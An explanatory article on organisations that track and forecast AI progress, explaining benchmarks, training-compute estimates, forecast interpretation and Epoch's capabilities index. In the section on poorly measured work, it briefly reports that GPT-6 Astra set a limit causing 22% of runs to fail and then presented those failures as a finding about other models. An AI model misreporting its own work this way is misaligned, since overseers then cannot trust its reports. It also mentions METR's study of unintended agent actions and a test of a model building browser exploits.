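# Groups that track and forecast AI progress for the public: what they measure, what influence they have, and how to judge their work

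## Which groups track AI progress for the public, and what do they do?

Analysis groups track the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) and publish data, measurements or forecasts for people outside the companies that build it. Most are small nonprofits, but Stanford University and the British government each run one. AI Impacts, one of the oldest, was founded in 2014, and most of the others started in 2021 or later.

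These groups exist because AI companies know more about their models than the public does. A company that trains a new model knows how much computing power it used, what data the model learned from, how it did on internal tests and what is coming next. Outsiders learn some of this when the model comes out and some of it never. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, one of the groups, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and even researchers outside the AI companies get "a limited and delayed view".

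AI companies seem to be disclosing less about their models. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found that industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. It also found that the developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades major AI companies on how much they disclose about such things, and its average score fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, according to Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

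Governments have to make decisions about AI even when the evidence is inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts too early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Better public evidence can shorten the wait for conclusive data, though it does not remove the dilemma.

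### What the groups produce

Epoch AI and Stanford's AI Index collect data. Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered facts about hundreds of machine-learning models because, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they thought the industry relied too much on hype and vibes. Their paper on trends in computing power did well enough that they set up an organisation, which Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates to April 2022. Epoch now keeps databases on AI models, chips, data centres and investment. Sevilla describes this as open-source intelligence, the spy agencies' term for drawing conclusions from publicly available material.

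Stanford HAI's *AI Index* grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and published its first report in 2017. It is intended for policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the general public, and its chapters cover topics from research and computing to jobs, medicine and public opinion. Much of the report compiles data from other organizations, which for the 2026 edition included LinkedIn, GitHub, McKinsey and Epoch AI. A reader who finds the same trend in the *AI Index* and on Epoch's website may therefore be looking at the same dataset twice.

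Evaluators run the models themselves. METR (pronounced "meter", for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little or no help, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has historically measured what agents can do, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. METR started as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and later became an independent nonprofit. It counts 2023 as its first full year of operation.

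The UK's AI Security Institute does comparable work from inside government. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. At the time, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and said the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, which eWeek read as a narrowing of its original mandate. AI companies let the institute test leading models before release, which few outsiders can do. Its work is mainly for the government, but it also publishes research and testing tools.

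The AI Futures Project writes scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how AI development might go. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, founded it (in October 2024, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Futures Project*). Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. A second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, illustrates the group's recommendations to US policymakers. The team also maintains an interactive mathematical model of when AI might reach various milestones.

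A few groups collect judgments on questions that have no dataset or test, such as the long-run dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute announced itself in December 2022. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying how accurate forecasters are. One of its first tasks was analysing a tournament in which over 200 subject experts and highly skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity over the next century and put probabilities on them. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. The group surveys AI researchers and sets out the evidence and disagreements on questions such as how much warning the world would get of a disruptive change.

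Metaculus runs a website where members of the public post forecasts and see how they turn out. In FAS's interview *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey*, Dempsey, of Metaculus, compared this with the scientific method, saying that a view of the world can earn trust through correct predictions, just as a theory does when it predicts the result of an experiment.

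Finally, the International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research on AI. It grew out of a request by world leaders at the Bletchley summit for a shared evidence base. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They do not make specific policy recommendations.

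These kinds of work overlap a good deal. Epoch AI also builds tests, runs models through them, forecasts economic effects and takes paid commissions, some from AI companies. The groups also draw on one another's research and staff. Bengio and colleagues used new work by the Forecasting Research Institute, included an Epoch AI researcher among their writers, and had AI Security Institute staff in their secretariat. So when several groups agree on something, some of them may not have looked into it separately.

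### How the work is meant to help

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its work should lead to better outcomes. Most analysis groups have roughly the same one. They aim to measure something about AI, publish the results and get people to read them, so that the results inform a decision and that decision improves an outcome.

The groups differ in what they hope their work will achieve. Sevilla's hope is the broadest. He thinks a society that knows more about AI will make better decisions on average, though he says he won't agree with every decision Epoch AI informs. METR wants the world to avoid catastrophic mistakes, and thinks this takes early warnings based on evidence and some way to check what developers are doing about the risk. AI Impacts hopes more modestly that clearer views might improve policy, point to neglected research, or give better estimates of what society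 gains from investing in AI.

Sevilla mentions in passing an example of how these groups' work can affect policy. Suppose a legislature wants safety rules to cover only the few developers of the largest models, so it applies them to developers who use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. An analysis group publishes an estimate of how many developers will cross that threshold in the next few years. An official reads it, sees that the rules will soon cover dozens of firms, and gets the threshold raised. The rules then still cover the firms they were meant for, and small developers are spared the paperwork.

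Each of these steps can fail. The estimate may be wrong, since the companies do not publish the numbers behind it. The group may be unable to share what it finds. Epoch AI, for example, hesitated to test models before their release because non-disclosure agreements might have kept it from telling anyone what it learned. The official may never see the estimate, or may see it only after the vote or in a headline that leaves out the range of error. Even if she reads it carefully, the threshold may already be settled for other reasons, in which case the work has informed no decision, however many people cite it. A well-informed decision can also turn out badly, for instance if a dangerous model needs less computing power than anyone expected.

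The groups acknowledge that better information may not lead to better decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute started from the premise that every decision rests on some prediction, so more accurate predictions should lead to better decisions. In the same announcement, it conceded that forecasting had "yet to realize its potential as a tool to inform decision-making". METR acknowledges that some decision-makers might see a danger clearly and still fail to coordinate to avert it.

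Good information about AI progress does not favour any one course of action. One of Epoch's co-founders left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another, who had worked with the same evidence on the trajectory of AI, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which creates data for training AI to automate people's jobs. The groups also disagree about whether their job includes recommending policy. Epoch declines to make official policy recommendations, whereas the AI Futures Project makes them openly.

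### Benchmarks and training compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch keeps most of them private because a model trained on the answers might reproduce them without solving the problems.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. For example, three models might score 20, 45 and 70 on a benchmark of 100 tasks, which ranks them clearly. Two years later, the best two models score 97 and 98. If three of the tasks have faulty answer keys, which is not unusual, the one-point difference doesn't show which model is better. The newer model may be far better than its rival at harder work, but these tasks are too easy to measure that. A benchmark also fails to separate models when it is so hard that they all score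 close to zero. Even a benchmark that does separate models measures performance under test conditions, which Bengio and colleagues note can differ from real use.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform in order to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Outsiders can often estimate it when the company is silent. Suppose that news reports and satellite images suggest a cluster of 10,000 chips, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at best, that the chips reach 40% of that speed in practice, and that training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then:

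10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

If the real cluster had 20,000 chips, the estimate would double, so such estimates have wide margins of error. Training compute also measures what went into a model, not what it can do. Developers now get much of their improvement from techniques they apply after the initial training, and two models with equal training compute can differ a lot in ability.

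### Forecasts, and the dates people quote from them

A probability forecast attaches a number to a claim that will turn out true or false, such as "there is a 70% chance that some model scores above 90 on this benchmark by the end of next year". If no model does, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, because she gave that outcome a 30% chance. It takes a long record of forecasts to establish her calibration, which is how well her stated probabilities match what happens. Of the claims to which she gave a 70% chance, about seven in ten should have come true.

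Forecasts of when something will happen are easier to misread. Imagine a forecaster who spreads her probability for some AI milestone over the coming years like this:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in that year | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 31% |
| Running total | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 63% | 69% | 100% |

Her modal date, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median date, which is as likely to be too early as too late, falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. Both dates accurately summarize her beliefs, but a newspaper that prints "expert predicts 2028" will mislead most readers, because she thinks there is a 70% chance that the milestone comes after 2028 or not at all. The two dates differ like this whenever a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities, as forecasts about AI usually do.

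A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. For example, a forecaster might give the milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if no government slows AI development, and 20% if one does. Her overall probability also depends on how likely she thinks a slowdown is. If she puts that at 25%, her overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Anyone who quotes the 60% without its condition overstates her view by ten percentage points. If a slowdown does happen, the 60% forecast is neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met.

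In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, each event depends on the events before it. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about a 35% chance of coming true. Real scenarios have many more than ten steps, so even a forecaster who finds every step plausible should expect some of them not to happen as described.

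## How do they decide what to measure?

Analysis groups can study only a small part of what happens in AI, so their choices affect which trends the public hears about. Epoch AI has put its reasons in writing. In his 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Sevilla says the main criterion for working on a benchmark is whether it will improve the public's understanding of where AI is heading. For work with clients and other partners, he lists five questions:

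- Will the project deepen Epoch's understanding of AI?
- Will the partner be making important decisions that affect AI's course?
- Can Epoch publish the work?
- Can Epoch learn from the partner?
- Is the price fair? Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients.

Sevilla treats these as preferences and allows exceptions, such as confidential advice to a government on a sensitive topic. He doesn't say how to weigh the questions against each other, so it helps to try them on actual cases.

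Epoch took on FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned, because it thought a hard mathematics benchmark would clarify how well AI can solve novel and difficult reasoning problems. That meets the main criterion, and OpenAI certainly makes important decisions about AI. The project only partly meets the criterion of publication, since Epoch publishes the scores but keeps most of the problems private. The essay does not mention what Epoch hoped to learn from OpenAI or what it charged. Sevilla thinks the project succeeded because FrontierMath became a popular measure of AI capabilities. But popularity is a weaker test than the criterion he set, since people can quote a score for years without getting any better at judging what AI can do in mathematics.

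In the essay, Sevilla expected that testing models before their release would improve Epoch's skill at evaluation and bring it closer to the AI companies, so the project does well on most of the questions. It might fail only the question about publication, because non-disclosure agreements could prevent Epoch from sharing the results, and that was enough to hold Epoch back in June 2025. METR and the AI Security Institute do test models before release. Anthropic named both among the outside testers of its Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The difference fits the groups' aims, because METR's early warnings are more useful before a release, while a result that Epoch can't share does little for public understanding.

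None of the five questions is about whether a project would speed up AI development. A group that considered faster progress dangerous would presumably add that question, but Sevilla says Epoch is neutral on whether faster progress is good, and will do work that advances or slows AI as long as the main purpose is public understanding.

### From training compute to inference capacity

Epoch's founders began with the computing power used to train models, largely because they could count it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) named computing power, data and better algorithms as the three basic drivers of progress, and called the first "the most readily quantified factor". Other researchers had linked computing power to what models can do, so it could also serve as a rough proxy for progress. The team collected 123 milestone systems and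 found that the computing power used in training had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards.

Even for training compute, which is easy to count, the result depended on which models the researchers included. An earlier analysis of 15 systems found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while another found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed these results to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. They saw two trends, with compute doubling every five to six months for ordinary models and about every ten months for a separate group of very large models that began in late 2015. They also acknowledged that they had picked the members of the large group by intuition and justified the choice statistically afterwards.

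Epoch added benchmarks to measure what models can do. Benchmarks saturate, usually within one to three years by Epoch AI's estimate, so Epoch has written harder tests and combined many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), launched in October 2025. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 50 research-level problems. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 48 private problems as solved by at least one model. It was already preparing a successor made of problems that no mathematician has solved, so no model can have memorised the answers. A computer can check proposed solutions.

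Epoch began tracking data centres as companies started spending tens of billions of dollars on single sites while disclosing little about them. A site is visible from above while still under construction, so tracking it gives early notice of how much computing power a company will have. Epoch's older database of AI computing clusters relied mainly on company disclosures and media reports. For the new one, announced in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), researchers use satellite images and building permits to check capacity independently.

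They look mainly at the cooling equipment, which is hard to hide. They identify and measure the chillers and cooling towers, infer how much power the whole site can draw, and compare the result with permits and company statements. A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, so a one-gigawatt site has roughly 770 megawatts for computing equipment. They then estimate the site's computing power from the type of chip and its efficiency. Identifying and measuring the cooling equipment is the hardest step for an outsider to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not detail how to analyse the images.

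The 13 sites in the first version were all in the United States and held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Epoch estimates the worldwide total from chip sales. In January 2026 it released a chip sales database covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and estimated the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch built the database from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

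Epoch's newest measure is for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Arithmetic operations per second are a poor measure of that capacity because a chip working through a long task for an AI agent also has to hold a lot of data in memory and exchange data with other chips. Newer chips have improved at this too, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed does. In November 2026 Epoch therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, presents as a comparison that takes memory and communication between chips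 into account.

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations but 4.6-fold on Epoch's new index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). For the index, Epoch estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once if each came with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. Its 90% range for growth on the index is 4.2- to 5.1-fold, which reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind were sold.

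That range leaves out another source of error. When Epoch checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip handled only about half the predicted load. The growth rate would still be right if every chip fell short by half, but 4.6 is too high if the newest chips fall further short than older ones, perhaps because their software is less mature. The index doesn't account for software maturity, and one check on one chip can't show whether newer chips fall further short.

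### Why METR counts in human working time

METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that models were improving rapidly on benchmarks but that the real-world meaning of the scores remained unclear. If a model goes from 40% to 60% on a coding benchmark, it has clearly improved, but a manager still can't tell which jobs to give it. METR therefore measured how long each task takes skilled people, and described a model by the length of task it completes half the time. People who have never heard of the benchmark can understand "two hours of a programmer's work", whereas the 174 points that Bogaart and colleagues report as the record on the ECI mean little unless you know how other models scored.

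Human time also puts very different tasks on one scale. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), calls it a "common currency" and takes the clear trend in METR's results as a sign that they measure something real. But he also notes that the measure has limits, because AI struggles with some simple spatial puzzles that people find easy and quickly does other things that would take a person extremely long.

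Exceptions like these seem to matter less within METR's own tasks, nearly all of which involve software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, found that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI well overall, with a notable kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. This supports using human time to measure the difficulty of software tasks, but it is little evidence that the measure would work as well for nursing or law.

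METR's time horizons also depend on whose time it counts. The people it timed knew the field but had no background on the particular task, according to *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting such times from models' results. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a competent newcomer two hours. Someone who had maintained the same program for years might finish in a fraction of that time.

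Measuring tasks by how long they take people is also expensive, because every new benchmark needs its own study of human workers. The expense grows as models improve and have to be tested on longer tasks, since timing a person on a month-long task takes a month. *BRIDGE* proposes estimating the times statistically instead.

### Important questions that someone can settle

Forecasters have to choose which questions to ask, and the most important ones often take too long to settle. For example, nobody can score a forecast about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 until decades from now. Forecasters can instead ask whether some model will pass 90% on a benchmark by December, which is easy to settle but may have no bearing on catastrophe.

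The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find important questions that can be settled. For a 2024 report on a method it calls conditional trees, it interviewed AI experts and highly skilled forecasters about which nearer events would most change their minds about the long-run danger from AI. Other forecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answer to each question.

For example, a forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks event A has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if not, she will lower it to 5%. Event B has a 50% chance, but would move her estimate only to 11% or 9%. On average, learning whether A happens will shift her estimate by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points, and learning whether B happens will shift it by one point. Whether A will happen is therefore the better question,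 even though A is less likely than B.

Someone then has to word the question so that people who disagree about AI will agree on the answer. "AI disrupts the job market" is too vague, but it could be replaced with "The official unemployment rate exceeds 8% in any month before 2030," although a recession could make that true even if AI played no part. The question's usefulness also depends on the beliefs behind it. If the experts are wrong about what leads to catastrophe, they will watch for the wrong events.

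### Pressures on the choice

Tasks are easier to measure when a computer can score them. It can run a program's tests in seconds, while an expert may need an hour to judge a research plan. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, acknowledge that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Ord notes that a computer could score all the tasks in METR's original study, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, works best on such tasks. So AI may improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure, and a trend based on them could overstate progress elsewhere.

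A benchmark that is easy to score can still be flawed. Epoch AI (2025) examined OSWorld, a popular test of how well AI uses a computer, and found that the tasks were simple and that success often depended on interpreting ambiguous instructions. Epoch now publishes reviews of other people's benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on four new reviews, in which Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. Epoch lacked the information to judge four others.

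Clients influence which work gets done first. Epoch completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. Google DeepMind paid for a report on AI in 2030 and for research on combining benchmark scores, and that research helped Epoch launch the ECI. The energy nonprofit EPRI commissioned work on the power demand of AI training. METR is funding a benchmark of long software projects. These are reasonable subjects, and a client's interest can show that a question matters to someone with a decision to make. But AI companies, energy companies and investors can pay for answers more easily than, say, schools in Kenya.

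The same impact report lists investigations that Epoch is ready to begin once it finds a funder. One would map who uses AI and for what, including in China and India. Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million, so the delay may partly reflect its priorities. But donors may have earmarked some of the money for other work or meant it for later years.

Epoch also chooses subjects that busy readers can take in quickly. It describes its Data Insights as short investigations for a busy audience, each built around one key graph and one takeaway. It published 38 of them in 2025, 2.7 times as many as the year before, while its output of reports and papers fell by 30% to 14. This format suits quantities that grow steadily and have a number for every quarter. It would be hard to draw such a chart of whether AI has made hospitals safer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten items between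 30 October and 18 November 2026, and six concern chips or computing power. One reports that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, another that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, and a third that the total computing power of the Google chips shipped in a quarter doubled.

### What stays poorly measured

Epoch AI's public dashboard covers models that anyone can use, so it leaves out whatever companies are still developing. Outsiders who test models before release see some of these, but usually on terms agreed with the company. Companies can also apply the public methods to their own unreleased models. In Epoch's survey of its readers, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that the company uses the score-combining method to understand its internal models. Google DeepMind can therefore compare its unreleased models with everyone else's released ones, which the public can't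 do.

Epoch tried to measure how well AI does messy real work by giving six models 11 tasks drawn from jobs at Epoch, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing the staff, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the employee standard.

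These results are good evidence that a model can score high on benchmarks and still do unreliable work. They are weaker evidence of how many jobs AI can do, because eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. If Epoch removes tasks once models master them, the remaining set will always make models look unready, however much work they have taken over.

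Outside the United States, data on AI hardware is improving faster than data on AI use. Epoch has begun tracking chip imports by country, and finds that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. It also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. But an Indian business may use a model that runs in Virginia, so the location of chips is a poor guide to where AI is used. To measure use, Epoch would rely on the unfunded study and more polling, which it was still only considering in January 2026.

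Harm is even harder to count, because victims may not know that AI was involved and attackers have no reason to report it. The groups mostly measure whether AI could do damage. In one Epoch test, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues expect such attacks to increase as more capable models become available. The experiment makes that plausible, but it was run offline in a test environment and doesn't measure how many people criminals have already attacked this way.

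## How is a single number for AI progress made?

Epoch AI and METR each sum up an AI model's abilities in a single number, which Epoch calls the ECI and METR calls the time horizon. Both calculate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to test results. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. Epoch has no such outside measure, so it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it.

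### Why one benchmark is not enough

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the ECI. It comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope, which is how steeply scores rise with capability:

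expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 150 is ten points above the difficulty, and 0.1 × 10 = 1, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. Other models would score as follows:

| Capability | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
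|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

If the best model's capability rose steadily from 140 to 180 over four years, its score on this benchmark would rise by 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points in successive years. Someone who watched only this benchmark might well conclude that AI progress was slowing to a stop.

How soon a benchmark saturates depends on its slope. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4.

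| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty better than WeirdML does, but it stops being useful sooner. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best models' scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML. This fits Epoch's estimate that benchmarks last one to three years.

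High scores also measure capability less precisely. On the invented benchmark above, going from 50% to 52% takes less than one extra point of capability, while going from 96% to 98% takes about seven. A couple of lucky answers near the top can therefore make a model look much more capable than it is. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the size of this effect with a toy model. In that model, a score of 50% on the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The post warns that its curves rest on very simplified assumptions, but any S-shaped curve flattens near the top, so some loss of precision is unavoidable.

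### How Epoch puts benchmarks on one scale

Epoch doesn't know any model's capability or any benchmark's difficulty in advance. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that explain all the scores at once. This works because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and three models have these scores:

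| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 12% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

Model B scored 73% on the old benchmark, which puts its capability ten points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the new one, which puts it 20 points below. The new benchmark is therefore 30 points harder. Model A's capability equals the old benchmark's difficulty and model C's equals the new one's, so C is 30 points more capable than A, even though they never took the same test.

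The comparison between A and C in this example depends on model B. If B scored 73% only because its developer had trained it on the old questions, and would otherwise have scored 50%, then C is only 20 points ahead of A. Epoch has many more scores, so a single bad one affects the result less, and Epoch can also estimate the slopes.

The real data contain the same kind of contrast. GPT-5 mini, at a medium setting, had an ECI of 142. Epoch AI recorded scores for it of 78% on a set of competition maths problems and 19% on FrontierMath. The fit accounts for both scores with a single capability value by assigning FrontierMath a higher difficulty.

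Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also includes older benchmarks, because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. Many of the older scores come from AI companies' own reports, and a company may publish only its best results. Epoch tries to offset this by running models itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish poor results as well as good ones. Epoch acknowledges that it will still overestimate a model if the developer trained it specifically to do well on certain benchmarks.

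The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Doubling all the differences and halving all the slopes would not change them either. Epoch therefore has to choose a scale, and it has set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI score is meaningful only relative to other scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, for example, a model that scores ten points higher than another has about 2.7 times the odds of success, whatever their scores.

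In this sense the scale is linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But a steady rise in the ECI doesn't imply a steady rise in everything people care about. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the time horizon grew exponentially when the ECI grew steadily.

### What changed in November 2026

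The older version of the ECI already estimated everything together and published error ranges. It put OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 (90% range 140.9 to 143.7) and the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These ranges overlap, and a reader can't tell from them how likely it is that Gemini was the more capable model.

In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which starts from broad assumptions about the unknown values and uses the data to narrow them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026) says that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The method uses only benchmark scores as data and makes no assumptions about how capability relates to a model's release date, developer or training compute.

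The new method normally produces 4,000 sets of values that could each plausibly explain the scores. A model's ECI is the average of its values across all the sets, and its 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of those values. If one model is ahead of another in 3,600 of the 4,000 sets, there is a 90% chance that it is more capable, provided the method's assumptions hold.

One of these assumptions is that scores become less noisy as they approach 0% or 100%. If scores near 50% typically differ from the prediction by ten percentage points, those near 95% differ by about four. Epoch AI also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

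Epoch then rescales every set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. These two models so have no range of error, and any uncertainty about the gap between them appears in the other models' ranges. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, 24 points above GPT-5. If the true gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 were 10% smaller than Epoch's estimate, and nothing else changed, Fable's lead over GPT-5 would be almost 27 points and its ECI about 177.

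The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of cut-off can affect the results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% on its own would put a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% would put it 69 points above and 99.99% would put it 92 points above. A perfect score gives little reason to choose one of these figures over another. Tim H (2026) criticised the index on this point two weeks after the change, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A model's other scores should limit the effect, but the most capable models, which readers care about most, tend to have the most perfect scores. Epoch could find out how much the choice matters by recalculating the index with several cut-offs.

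Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where the curves are steep enough to be informative. Previously, any four scores were enough. The new rule makes the estimates more reliable, but it also prevents Epoch from rating a very strong model until there are four benchmarks hard enough for it.

### What a single score hides

A model can have the highest ECI without being the best choice for a given job. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate scores for the two fields:

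| | Overall ECI | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra's lead came partly from mathematics, where it scored a record 170. A software company that chose its model by the overall index would have picked the one with the lower score for software work. The problem is worse for specialised models, which can get a low ECI despite being very good in their field.

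*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild of the index, replaced the single scale with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It found that models had passed every level of human performance it considered on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but that human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence. It cautioned that the science result may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

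The extra detail made the results less stable. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates at which models pass various human levels by a few months to years. Epoch's single scale is cruder, but Epoch requires separate runs of its calculation to agree closely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* set out the approach behind the index and called it "just an early attempt" at combining benchmarks.

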